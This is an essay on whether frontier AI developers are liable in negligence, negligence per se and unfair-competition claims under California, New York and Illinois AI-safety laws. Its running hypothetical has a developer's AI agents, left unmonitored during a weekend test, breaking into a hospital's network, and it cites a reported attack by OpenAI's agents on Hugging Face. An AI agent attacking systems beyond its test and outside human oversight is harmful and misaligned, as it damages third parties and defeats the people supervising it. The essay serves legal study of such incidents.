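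Duty is harder to establish when a human user does the harm. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the plaintiff's reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company. In the example case, no outside user chose to attack the hospital, so the developer can't blame a user's decision for the harm.

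### The developer's own safety rule in California

"Reasonable care" is a vague standard, and most jurors don't know how closely a careful company would watch its AI agents. The developer's own written rule gives them something specific to compare its conduct with.

California's leading case on such rules began with a car crash in 1962. A Los Angeles police officer answering a bank robbery call drove through an intersection and hit a motorist, who died two days later. Witnesses said that the officer's light was red and that he was doing 40 to 60 miles an hour. Police training bulletins advised slowing to about 15 at a blind intersection when going against the signal. The trial judge kept the bulletins out of evidence, and the jury found for the city, ten to two.

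In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), Justice Tobriner reversed the judgment because the jury should have seen the bulletins. He reasoned mainly that an employer's safety rule reflects an informed judgment about which precautions are practical without interfering too much with the work, and that an employee who breaks such a rule may be careless for breaking it, whatever it requires.

Both reasons help the hospital. The developer implied that round-the-clock monitoring was feasible when it promised to provide it, and its managers disregarded the company's own rule when they left the desk empty at weekends. Tobriner also held that a jury should measure a trained officer against a reasonable person with the same superior knowledge. Frontier developers know more about how their agents behave than almost anyone else. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues for a similar "reasonable AI developer"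 standard and points out that a company's internal safety reports are admissible to prove what it knew or could foresee.

The developer could reply that a framework is a general description of its approach, not a rule. The city said much the same about its bulletins, and the dissenting judge agreed, calling them lectures that the majority had quoted out of context. The majority focused on whether a document gave a specific indication of how the employer had balanced safety against efficiency. A promise of round-the-clock human monitoring does that, unlike a promise to "take safety seriously", which a judge could exclude because it only repeats the general duty of care.

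The developer's stronger reply is that it promised more than reasonable care requires. Tobriner accepted that an employer may explain a rule as an "excess of caution". His example was a bulletin that told officers to assume all other motorists were partly deaf, inattentive and likely to panic at a siren. A jury might well see weekend monitoring as an excess of caution too if, say, the company had good automatic alarms and an engineer on call.

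A developer could also tell the jury that it wrote the rule to prevent catastrophes, not a hack of a single hospital. A judge can exclude a rule that is irrelevant to the facts, but this one is clearly relevant, since the same staff would have been looking for both. The law's purpose matters more if the hospital relies on negligence per se, the statutory presumption of carelessness. The developer also could not easily claim that it had quietly dropped the rule. In *Dillenbeck*, the city had the burden of showing that its bulletins were out of date, and the TFAIA requires a developer to publish material changes to its framework.

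Finally, the developer could argue that companies will stop writing safety rules if plaintiffs can use them in court. Tobriner thought this unlikely, because safety rules prevent accidents and so reduce a company's total liability. The company can also argue that its rule asks for more than reasonable care. Large frontier developers now have to publish a framework, although they could promise less in it.

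The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights warns companies that plaintiffs can present aspirational language as a "self-imposed duty". This is sensible drafting advice, but it slightly overstates California law. A company's own rule is evidence of what reasonable care requires, and jurors can decide that the company was careful enough without following it.

### Rules stricter than ordinary care in New York

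The same framework would be much less useful in New York. During a performance at the Metropolitan Opera in 2001, a man with Parkinson's disease came back late from intermission in the dark, lost his balance and knocked another patron, Estelle Gilson, down four steps. Under the opera's staff rules, ushers were supposed to escort people to their seats with flashlights when the lights were low, but none had escorted him.

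Ciparick held that the rule required more than ordinary care, so it could not be a basis for liability. She relied on *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), in which the same court had said that breaking an internal rule stricter than reasonable care is not even evidence of negligence. New York Appellate Digest's *Internal Rule That Bus Driver Must Assist Passengers off the Bus* (2017) describes a later case in which the bus company avoided liability for the same reason.

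This makes the hospital's argument circular. It wants to use the framework to show that reasonable care includes weekend monitoring, but the broken promise counts as evidence only if the hospital first shows by other means that the promise didn't go beyond reasonable care. For that, it would need expert testimony, evidence of other companies' practices or warnings from the developer's own staff. If these persuade the judge, the hospital can then use the framework to show that the developer knew what to do.

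The developer would compare its monitoring desk to the opera's ushers and point out that no statute requires round-the-clock monitoring. But ordinary care often includes precautions that no statute requires, and the care required increases with the danger. Agents that can break into a hospital are more dangerous than a dim aisle, so a New York judge could reasonably treat weekend monitoring as ordinary care.

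In its earlier ruling in the opera case, *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera*, New York's intermediate appeals court left open a possible exception for a plaintiff who had relied on the internal rule to her detriment. The hospital in the example hadn't relied on the framework, so the exception wouldn't help it. In Illinois, *Rhodes v. Illinois Central Gulf Railroad* (1996) held that a company's internal rules generally don't create a duty that the law doesn't impose. That holding would matter less here, because the developer probably owes the hospital a duty anyway.

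These differences give an injured hospital outside California a reason to sue in California if it can, and to argue that California law applies because the company ran the test and set the staffing there.

### What other developers do

The hospital could also compare the developer with its rivals. If most of them monitor their agents at weekends, a jury may treat the developer's failure to do so as evidence of negligence. Tobriner thought that breaking the company's own rule was more persuasive evidence than departing from custom, because it also means disobeying an explicit instruction.

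According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported cases about technology in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* and concluded that such a failure is rarely enough on its own. Both claims can be true, because strong evidence may still not convince a jury.

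But companies' frameworks are poor proof of custom, because they show what companies promise rather than what they do. The developer in the example broke its promise, and its rivals may be no better, so the hospital would need evidence of their actual staffing. The rivals' practices may also differ. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an industry baseline is forming around risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but that list doesn't include weekend staffing.

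The hospital can still win even if every developer leaves its desk empty at weekends. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed weather reports that would have led them to take shelter in harbor. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a good receiver was cheap and an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution.

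Hand later expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Reasonable care requires a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose weekend monitoring costs $2 million a year and the only foreseeable loss is one $40 million attack. The monitoring is worth paying for if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 5 percentage points, since 5% of $40 million is $2 million. If the foreseeable losses across all possible victims come to $400 million, the threshold falls to half a percentage point. Courts don't expect juries to do this arithmetic, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that lawyers disagree about the formula, but the example shows why a fairly unlikely attack can justify weekend monitoring.

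*Operational Agency* concludes from the tugboat case that having safety logs and risk assessments available creates a duty to act on them, which is probably too broad. Hand was considering a device that was cheap and known to work, and the hospital would have to show that having people watch screens is also cheap and known to work.

### Promises that other people rely on

A company can also take on a duty of care by undertaking to protect someone. Kruger listed this as one of the exceptions to the rule that people needn't protect strangers. The usual statement of it is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law that courts often follow. It applies to someone who undertakes services for another person and should recognize that a third person's safety depends on them. If he is careless, he can be liable to that third person for physical harm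 in any of these situations:

1. His carelessness increased the risk of harm.
2. He had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the third person.
3. The harm happened because the other person or the third person relied on him.

The hospital's case fits this poorly. The developer would say that it monitors its agents for its own purposes and provides no service to anyone else. It hadn't taken over anyone else's duty to the hospital, and the hospital can't have relied on the framework because it had never read it.

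The empty desk also left the hospital no less safe than if the developer had never promised monitoring. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist sued over a crash at a dangerous intersection where traffic lights had been delayed. The California Supreme Court rejected his undertaking claim because the delay had only left an existing danger in place. The hospital has a stronger claim under the ordinary duty not to create risks, which covers the developer's decision to run the agents.

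Reliance would be easier to prove for a company that works closely with the developer. Suppose a cloud provider hosts the tests, reads the framework and drops its own weekend watch because it believes someone at the developer is on duty. If the agents then ruin its servers, the provider has a good claim under section 324A. The theory could also help in cases about misuse. If a developer promises to report violent threats to the police, a victim's family could argue that the promise created a duty the developer wouldn't otherwise owe.

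### Complying with a weak framework

Suppose instead that the developer promises in its framework to monitor on weekdays only, and does exactly that. It has complied with that part of the TFAIA, but the hospital can still argue that a reasonable developer would have promised more.

Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive in negligence cases. Even detailed government safety rules usually set only a minimum. A developer's framework deserves less deference than those rules because the developer wrote it. If following the framework were a complete defense, developers could lower the standard of care by revising it.

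Compliance still helps the developer as evidence that it thought about the risk and kept to a plan. A framework that outside experts had reviewed would be more convincing. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that following industry standards and voluntary guides could also help a developer defend itself against a charge of recklessness, which is more serious than negligence.

Some proposals would give compliance more weight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that join a system of private oversight from tort suits over users' misuse of their models. The paper also discusses a weaker version, in which courts would presume that a participating developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. None of the three state laws contains either protection. The main proposal also wouldn't cover the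 example case, because it preserves liability for harm from a developer's own use of its models.

Lawmakers could instead have written a duty of care into the statute. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A Lawfare article about the bill argued that courts could hear negligence claims against AI developers even without it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the TFAIA as turning debates about AI safety into a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. That description fits SB 1047 better, since the TFAIA mainly holds developers to plans they write themselves.

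Legal scholars disagree about how much weight plans and standards of this kind should carry. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use AI standards mainly as evidence, for example to support an expert's testimony or to show that a precaution was feasible. They think courts are unlikely to let these standards define the duty of care, because the standards have appeared unusually early, before engineers have settled on good practice or learned much from accidents.

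Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also prefers ordinary negligence but would make breach easier to prove. When a model does something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, he would let the plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. If courts adopted this malfunction rule, the hospital could get to trial without relying on the framework. For now, the framework remains one of its best pieces of evidence. Ramakrishnan also worries that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and he concludes that lawsuits can't replace regulation that applies before harm occurs.

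### A precedent from health privacy

Courts have already used a statute with no private right of action to inform the standard of care. The best-known example involves HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which patients can't sue under.

In *Byrne v. Avery Center* (2014), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that HIPAA's rules could inform the standard of care in a negligence suit, to the extent that following them had become common practice among the state's health care providers. Emily Byrne had told her gynecology practice, the Avery Center, not to give her medical records to a former partner. When he filed a paternity suit and subpoenaed the records, the practice mailed them to the court without telling her. He read them there and, she said, then harassed and threatened her. The trial judge dismissed her negligence claims on the ground that HIPAA preempted them, and the state Supreme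 Court reversed that ruling.

The case helps the hospital most in California, because HIPAA, like the TFAIA, has no express disclaimer of private suits. But a Connecticut decision doesn't bind California's courts.

The two laws also give a jury different guidance. HIPAA's regulations set out industry-wide steps that a provider should take when it receives a subpoena, whereas the TFAIA requires each developer to follow its own plan. The detail useful to a jury is therefore in the plan.

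Byrne still had to establish a duty. When her case returned to the Connecticut Supreme Court in 2018, the court recognized a common-law duty arising from the confidential relationship between doctor and patient. HIPAA could help show what a careful practice would do. A frontier AI framework would probably also serve as evidence of reasonable care without creating the duty itself.

### Whether weekend monitoring would have stopped the attack

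The hospital must show that someone at the desk would probably have prevented the attack or cut it short. The broken promise says little about this. A few facts about that weekend would matter much more:

- how long the attack took
- whether the agents' activity would have looked suspicious on the monitor's screen
- whether the person on duty could have stopped the test without waiting for a manager
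- how often the weekday staff had caught similar behavior

In July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were active for about two and a half days, which would have given an alert monitor plenty of time to catch them. A negligence claim would be much weaker if the attack had been over in ten minutes, if the agents had disguised what they were doing, or if the weekday staff had already missed the same warning signs.

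The burden of proof makes the result largely all-or-nothing. If the jury decides there was a 60% chance that a monitor would have prevented the attack, the hospital has proved causation and can seek its full loss. If the jury puts the chance at 40%, the hospital gets nothing, rather than 40% of its loss. The hospital can sometimes divide the loss by time, though. If the first $10 million of damage happened before anyone could have reacted, it can still claim the other $30 million by proving that a monitor would have stopped the attack at that point.

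A sensible lawyer for the hospital would therefore make other arguments besides the one about the empty desk, such as that the developer was careless to connect the agents to the internet or to run the test without an automatic shutoff. These arguments become stronger if the jury believes that no human could have reacted in time, because a careful company wouldn't rely on human monitors to contain agents that are too fast for them.

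Developers can often also argue that someone else's act broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that when a user jailbreaks a model (tricks it into ignoring its restrictions), the developer should be excused only if the jailbreak was sophisticated. In the example case, no user intervened. The developer could blame the hospital's poor security, but a foreseeable weakness in the victim's defenses usually reduces the damages rather than defeating the claim. If the jury found the hospital 25% at fault, for example, the hospital would recover 75% of its compensable loss.

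The patient has to prove more steps: that the agents disrupted the hospital's systems, that the disruption delayed treatment, and that the delay made the patient's condition worse. Doctors may disagree about the last step, especially if the patient was already very ill. The hospital may also have been careless in having no paper backup. In California, the developer could still have to pay all of the patient's medical costs and lost earnings, but it would owe only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

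### The hospital's financial losses

The developer's best defense may be that the plaintiffs lost only money, regardless of the framework. In October 2015, a storage facility near Los Angeles began leaking natural gas, and the leak took four months to control. About 15,000 people moved out of the area, and local businesses lost many of their customers. The businesses sued the gas company for lost income, but none of the named plaintiffs claimed injury to people or property.

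In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Justice Cuéllar (2019) rejected their negligence claims. He accepted that courts presume a duty of care when a plaintiff suffers physical harm, but held that they don't for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from personal injury or property damage. His main reason was the difficulty of limiting who can sue. If a restaurant a mile from the leak can sue, perhaps its suppliers and their employees can too, and foreseeability alone provides almost no limit.

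The main exception is a special relationship, which here means that someone carried out a transaction carelessly and harmed a person it was meant to benefit. A notary who botches a will can owe money to the intended heir, and a contractor who finishes a restaurant late can owe the tenant, even though the landlord hired him. The hospital in the example was not the intended beneficiary of any transaction. If the hospital pointed to the framework, the developer would compare that document to a public audit report. Thousands of investors may read such a report, but the California Supreme Court held in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) that auditors don't owe all of them a general duty of care.

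So the hospital's best argument is that the attack damaged its property. Suppose it spent $6 million replacing servers that the agents had ruined, and lost $34 million because it had to cancel operations while the servers were down. If the lost income resulted from the damage to the servers, the hospital has a good claim to the whole $40 million. If the agents only copied files or locked staff out for a week, the developer would argue that the attack caused no physical damage and that the entire loss was economic.

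Courts have not settled how this rule applies to data and computers that still work once someone restores them. The hospital could find some support in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), where the California Supreme Court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass to a company's computers because they neither damaged the machines nor impaired their functioning. The hospital could argue that an attack that does impair its computers injures its property. But trespass is an intentional wrong with its own rules, so a judge could accept that reasoning and still dismiss the negligence claim.

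The hospital can also distinguish the gas leak case on its facts. Cuéllar was concerned with losses from "mere proximity to an industrial accident", whereas the agents broke into the hospital's own network. A court could compensate the hospital without deciding how far from an accident liability should extend. A neighboring clinic that lost referrals while the hospital's systems were down would be much like the businesses near the leak, and would probably lose.

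Public Justice's *Southern California Gas Company v. Superior Court of Los Angeles County* notes that the court seemed to regret the result and suggested that the legislature might be able to improve the rule. For AI, Ramakrishnan would have judges make part of that change themselves, by extending the duty of care to economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human who commits a serious wrong. Breaking into a hospital's network would be an obvious candidate. Until courts or legislators accept such a change, the hospital's lawyers should probably spend as much effort on proving damage to its computers as on proving that the developer violated its framework.

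## Negligence per se: breaking the framework as breaking a statute

Besides using the framework as evidence of reasonable care, the hospital can argue that the developer broke a statute by leaving the desk empty at weekends, because the TFAIA requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework. The hospital can then argue that the court should presume the developer was careless, under a rule called negligence per se.

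California's version is in section 669 of the Evidence Code. Under the text in Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 669*, a court presumes a lack of due care if four conditions hold:

1. The defendant violated a statute, an ordinance or a public entity's regulation.
2. The violation caused death or injury to a person or to property.
3. The harm came from the kind of event that the lawmakers meant to prevent.
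4. The victim belongs to the class of people the lawmakers meant to protect.

Juries normally decide the first two conditions and judges the last two, so the developer can challenge the last two before trial.

### What the presumption changes

In California, negligence per se is a presumption within a negligence claim, not a separate claim. It would help the hospital only with breach, so the hospital would still have to prove duty, causation and a loss that the law compensates.

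The presumption helps the hospital in two ways. First, it shifts the burden of proof. If the jury thinks the arguments about weekend staffing are evenly balanced, the hospital wins, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the developer would win.

To rebut the presumption, the developer must show that it did what could reasonably be expected of a prudent person "who desired to comply with the law". This weakens the defense that round-the-clock monitoring was excessive, because a company that wanted to comply would have staffed the desk or changed the framework, even if it thought the promise went too far.

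A developer would have a better excuse if it had scheduled someone for the weekend and that person had collapsed on duty. But the developer in the example never scheduled anyone for weekends, and under *CACI No. 420*, a model jury instruction on Justia, a judge shouldn't invite the jury to consider an attempt to comply when there is no evidence of one.

The presumption can decide a case even when the jury already knows about the law. Horvitz & Levy's *Negligence per se instruction required where statute explicitly spells out the standard* (2025) describes a suit against a driver who hit the plaintiff while turning left across three lanes. The trial judge told the jury about the right-of-way statute but refused to instruct it on negligence per se. The jury found for the driver, and the appeal court reversed.

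### From a broken promise to a broken statute

The hospital's argument for the first condition runs as follows:

1. The TFAIA is a statute.
2. It requires a large frontier developer to "comply with" its published framework.
3. This developer's framework promises round-the-clock human monitoring of agents in internal tests.
4. The developer had no one monitoring them at weekends.
5. So the developer violated a statute.

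Staffing records would probably settle the fourth step. Under *CACI No. 419*, also on Justia, a judge can tell the jury that a violation occurred if the defendant admits it or nobody disputes the evidence.

The second step is more open to attack, because the only rule about weekend monitoring is in a document the company wrote for itself. The Supreme Court of California faced a similar problem with a police manual in *Peterson v. City of Long Beach* (1979). In 1972, a Long Beach officer answering a mistaken burglary call had shot and killed Roland Peterson as he ran from his own apartment. The manual allowed officers to fire only in listed circumstances, after all other means had failed. The court held by four votes to three that the manual was a regulation of a public entity, so breaking it raised the presumption.

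The legislature later reversed that result. Under the current section 669.1, which Counsel Stack's *California Evidence Code § 669.1* dates to 1987, a government's manual or guideline for its employees doesn't count as a statute, ordinance or regulation unless the government has formally adopted it as one. A developer would argue that a private company's plan has an even weaker claim to that status.

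The hospital could answer that it relies on the TFAIA itself, which makes noncompliance with the framework a violation, and isn't treating the framework as a regulation. Long Beach's charter weakens this distinction. It also required the police to follow the city manager's rules, so an officer who broke the manual had arguably broken the charter too, and section 669.1 would still block the presumption. But the wording in Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 669.1* covers only rules "of state or local government" for public employees, not a plan that a statute requires a private company to follow.

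The hospital's lawyers would need to make this argument explicitly. In *Carmichael v. Café Sevilla of Riverside, Inc* (2025, on FindLaw), people hurt in a shooting at a rap concert relied on the security conditions in a nightclub's city permit. They lost partly because they never explained why a permit should count as a statute, ordinance or regulation, and the appeal court refused to make the argument for them.

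Federal safety law also gives legal force to plans that companies write. The pipeline rule in eCFR's *§ 195.402 Procedural manual for operations, maintenance, and emergencies* requires each operator to "prepare and follow" a manual for its own system. The railroad safety law is a closer comparison because it addresses private suits. As *Going Off the Rails* explains, Congress amended that law in 2007 to protect certain state-law claims from preemption, including claims that a railroad broke "its own plan, rule, or standard" created under a federal regulation. But the amendment lists such plans separately from the "Federal standard of care", and it settles only whether a suit can go forward, not whether breaking a plan proves negligence.

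A more basic objection is that no lawmaker decided that AI agents need human monitors at weekends. A court can presume that a speeding driver was careless because lawmakers have already decided how fast a careful person drives on that road. The monitoring requirement comes from the developer's own promise, so a rival that ran exactly the same test but had promised only weekday monitoring would face no presumption.

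The hospital could reply that the legislature left the choice of safeguards to the companies that know the most about the risks, then made each company's choice binding. That fits the text of section 669, whose first condition is that the defendant violated a statute, regardless of who worked out the details, so the first condition is probably met. A judge who dislikes presuming negligence from rules a company wrote for itself could still find that another condition isn't met.

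### A safety law or a disclosure law

A developer would argue that the TFAIA is meant to inform the public, and that a hospital hurt by a cyberattack hasn't suffered from a lack of information. The act's name includes the word "transparency", and the California Legislature begins the finding that mentions due care by declaring an intent "to create more transparency". On this reading, the act governs disclosure and leaves safety to ordinary negligence law.

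Some of the act's duties concern only disclosure. If a developer published a transparency report a week late, a hospital that was hacked could hardly claim that such delays lead to hacking. But the act also requires developers to "implement" and "comply with" what they disclose, which a law concerned only with disclosure would not need to do. It defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and the findings mention AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as reasons for concern.

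A court could therefore treat the duty to comply as a safety rule and the duty to publish as a disclosure rule, even though both appear in the same sentence of the act. That would help the hospital, whose complaint is about the missing monitors. It would gain little by also claiming that the developer had described its monitoring badly.

### Harm below the catastrophic threshold

The third condition is the hardest for the hospital to meet. The framework duty concerns catastrophic risk, and the harm in the example case is far below the act's threshold for a catastrophe. The developer would argue that the legislature meant to prevent catastrophes, and that any protection against smaller attacks is a side effect.

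California courts have rejected claims for this reason. In *Bologna v. City and County of San Francisco* (2011), a man with earlier drug arrests shot and killed a father and his sons. The family argued that the city had broken a state law by not reporting him to federal immigration authorities after those arrests. The appeal court held that the legislature had passed the law to fight the drug trade. It said that reporting might also prevent murders, but that this "incidental" benefit could not support the presumption.

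*Carmichael* is stricter still. Concertgoers who were shot claimed that the nightclub had broken its permit conditions, including some about security. The court decided that the city had written the permit to protect the general public from disturbance by the nightclub, and that protecting customers from violence inside was incidental. A developer can similarly argue that protecting one hospital is incidental to a catastrophe law.

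The hospital could reply that section 669 refers to the "nature" of the event, not its size. The TFAIA's definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of conduct, and one of them is a cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight, which is what happened here. If a legislature passed a dam safety law to prevent a flood from drowning a town, a court could sensibly apply the presumption to a smaller flood that drowned one farmer.

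The patient can add that developers must report any loss of control that causes bodily injury, even to one person. The legislature evidently cared about injuries on that scale. But it may have cared about them mainly as warnings, since the findings describe incident reports as a way to alert authorities to "ongoing and emerging risks". This argument helps the hospital less because a loss of control that damages only property doesn't trigger the reporting duty.

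The hospital's lost income is a separate problem. Section 669 requires injury "to person or property", so the hospital may again have to show that the agents damaged its computers. The TFAIA defines property to include "intangible property", which would help the hospital claim for corrupted data, but that definition applies only within the act.

On balance, a judge who follows *Carmichael* would probably refuse the hospital the presumption. The patient has a somewhat better chance.

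### The public as a protected class

The fourth condition is easier. A developer might say that a law meant to protect everyone protects no particular class, but California's courts have accepted very broad classes. In *Vesely v. Sager* (1971), a motorist sued a bar owner who had kept serving a customer until he was drunk. The state's Supreme Court held that the legislature had banned such sales to protect the general public, so the motorist qualified. (The legislature later shielded most sellers of alcohol from these suits, but it did not narrow the classes that section 669 can cover.)

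The TFAIA's findings refer to "protection of the public", and its definition of catastrophic risk counts deaths and injuries regardless of who the victims are. A hospital attacked by AI agents should fit the protected class if its harm meets the third condition.

The developer could instead argue that it owes compliance to the state alone. LexPlug's *Selger v. Steven Brothers, Inc* summarizes a 1990 case in which a pedestrian sued a store over dog feces on the sidewalk outside. A city ordinance required the store to keep the sidewalk clean, but the appeal court held that the store owed this duty to the city, not to pedestrians. The comparison is weak because the ordinance in effect made stores help look after the city's property, whereas a developer that monitors its own agents isn't doing California's work. The attorney general's exclusive power to collect penalties determines who can punish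 a violation, not whom the legislature wanted to protect.

### How definite the promise must be

A court can presume negligence from a broken rule only if the rule is clear enough for the court to tell whether it was broken. The majority in *Peterson* rejected the trial judge's view that the police manual contained mere guidelines, because the manual used commands such as "shall not discharge a firearm". A framework that promises round-the-clock human monitoring is similarly clear, but a promise of "appropriate oversight" would leave the jury to decide what was appropriate, as in an ordinary negligence case.

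Data-breach plaintiffs have faced this problem when relying on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices but contains no specific rules on computer security. In 2017, hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. Consumers sued for negligence, arguing that Equifax's poor security was an unfair practice and therefore broke section 5.

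Equifax objected that section 5 imposed no specific duty, but the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia let the claim proceed in its *Opinion and Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2019). The court found that the consumers had adequately alleged a violation, a harm of the kind section 5 is meant to prevent, and membership of the class it protects. Equifax also relied on *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), in which an appeals court had thrown out a data-security order as too vague. The district court answered that *LabMD* concerned the wording of one order and did not hold that inadequate security falls outside section 5.

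Banks that had issued payment cards also sued. *Northern District of Georgia Rules in Equifax Data Breach Cases* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2019) reports that the court held the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, too indefinite by itself to support negligence per se. But the court found the Safeguards Rule, a regulation that the Federal Trade Commission wrote under that act, specific enough.

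That ruling resembles the hospital's argument that a general statute and a more detailed document together supply the standard. However, a public agency wrote the Safeguards Rule, while the defendant wrote the framework.

Other judges have rejected such claims. In *In re Sonic Corp.* (2020), a federal judge in Ohio found no objective standard in section 5 that a company could break. In February 2026, a federal judge in Texas dismissed claims based on both section 5 and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act because Texas law doesn't recognize them, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Era Enterprises Convinces Court to Narrow Data Breach Suit* (2026). The Equifax rulings also carry somewhat less weight now, because a few months after them Georgia's Supreme Court rejected the broad duty "to all the world" on which the district court had based the consumers' ordinary negligence claim.

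None of these decisions binds a California court, and they help the hospital only in arguing that the promise is definite enough to serve as a standard. A promise to have people watching at all hours is far more precise than a ban on unfair practices, so a judge who found section 5 definite enough should accept the promise too. But section 5 has no catastrophic threshold, so the data-breach plaintiffs never had to explain why a law about disasters should cover their smaller losses.

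### New York and Illinois

New York's rule is stronger than California's on paper. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit and killed a man who was driving his buggy at night without the lights required by statute. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that leaving off the lights without an excuse was negligence in itself, not just evidence of it. New York's highest court confirmed in *Elliott v. City of New York* (2001) that this rule applies when a defendant breaks a specific duty in a state statute. Breaking a city ordinance is only some evidence of negligence.

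The RAISE Act is a state statute, but its disclaimer of private rights of action will probably defeat claims of negligence per se. New York judges have been wary of the doctrine even without such a disclaimer. In *Lugo v. St. Nicholas Associates* (2003), a trial judge refused to treat a breach of the Americans with Disabilities Act as negligence per se, because that would in effect have given the plaintiff a private claim that federal law doesn't recognize.

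A hospital suing in New York should therefore argue only that the violation is some evidence of negligence, as violating an ordinance would be, and leave the jury free to disagree. This would still help, because New York courts don't treat a company's breach of its own internal rule as evidence of negligence when the rule is stricter than ordinary care. The hospital could argue that a framework is no longer just an internal rule once a statute requires the company to follow it. The developer would call this a way around the disclaimer, but the hospital would be using the violation to support a negligence claim that existed before the act.

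In Illinois, breaking a statute that protects life or property is prima facie evidence of negligence. That is enough to get the plaintiff to a jury, but the defendant can rebut it by showing that it acted reasonably. The violation is negligence per se only if the legislature clearly intended strict liability. AISMA shows no such intention, and its disclaimer makes one harder to infer.

The weaker Illinois rule has a better chance of surviving the disclaimer. In *Abbasi v. Paraskevoulakos* (1999), a child was poisoned by lead paint in a rented home. The Illinois Supreme Court refused to imply a private right of action under the state's lead poisoning law, partly because the family could already sue for negligence and use a violation of that law as prima facie evidence. The court thus accepted that a statute could help prove negligence without creating a private right of action. The lead law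 had no express disclaimer, so a developer would argue that *Abbasi* doesn't settle the question for AISMA. But the AISMA disclaimer concerns rights to sue, and using a violation as prima facie evidence doesn't create one. For now, the hospital's difficulty is that the Illinois duty to follow a framework doesn't start until 2028.

### The same attack with 60 deaths

Suppose the agents' attack spreads that weekend through a shared software supplier to a dozen hospitals, and 60 patients die because their treatment stops. The families sue in California.

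The objection about the catastrophic threshold no longer applies, because an unsupervised cyberattack has killed more than 50 people in a single incident. Preventing such an incident is more than an incidental benefit of the TFAIA. The families are clearly among the people the act protects, and the rule on purely financial losses doesn't affect their claims for the deaths.

The developer can still argue that the framework is a private document and that the TFAIA is mainly about disclosure. If the framework had promised only "appropriate oversight", the families would have no definite rule to rely on. Each family would also have to prove that weekend monitoring would probably have saved their relative. In New York and Illinois, the disclaimers would apply just as they do to a single injury.

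Treating the threshold as a strict count of victims also causes a problem in the larger case. If 50 patients died, no family would get the presumption, but if one more died, they all might. Suppose the developer's experts persuaded the jury that 12 of the 60 were so ill that they would have died that weekend anyway. The attack would then have killed 48 people, and the families of those 48 could lose the presumption because of medical evidence about other patients.

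A court could avoid this by asking what the developer should have foreseen before the weekend began, since the threshold is about risk, not the eventual number of victims. This would also help the hospital in the original example, if it could show that the unwatched agents were capable of disabling dozens of hospitals and that only luck kept the damage to $40 million.

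## California unfair competition claims that borrow the frontier law

The TFAIA's focus on catastrophes is the hospital's main obstacle to negligence per se, but it doesn't block a claim under the UCL. A UCL plaintiff doesn't have to show that the borrowed law was meant to prevent this kind of harm or protect this kind of victim. The hospital also wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless, because it's enough that the developer broke the law.

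But the hospital can't recover damages under the UCL, so even if it won on every point, it would get none of its $40 million. It would therefore bring the UCL claim alongside a negligence claim, mainly to get a court order about weekend monitoring.

### Borrowing under the "unlawful" test

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code bans "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other federal, state or local law, civil or criminal. The hospital would again argue that the developer violated the TFAIA by leaving the desk empty at weekends. It would add that the violation was an unlawful business practice because the developer committed it in the course of its business, and that the hospital lost money or property as a result.

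As in a negligence claim, the hospital faces the difficulty of proving that the lack of weekend monitoring caused its loss. But the developer can't argue that monitoring only on weekdays was careful enough, because the TFAIA requires it to keep the promise it published.

A UCL claim that borrows the TFAIA's ban on false statements would be harder, because the ban has a good-faith exception. A reasonable statement made in good faith doesn't violate the TFAIA, so it can't be unlawful under the UCL on that ground.

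The leading case on borrowing from a statute that private people can't enforce is *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998). Stop Youth Addiction, a company, sued the supermarket chain Lucky Stores for selling cigarettes to children. The Penal Code bans such sales, but only prosecutors can bring charges, and a separate tobacco law gave the state health department its own enforcement powers. Lucky argued that the two laws together ruled out a private suit. The California Supreme Court let the case go ahead, holding that the company could sue under the UCL whether or not the Penal Code gave it a right to sue.

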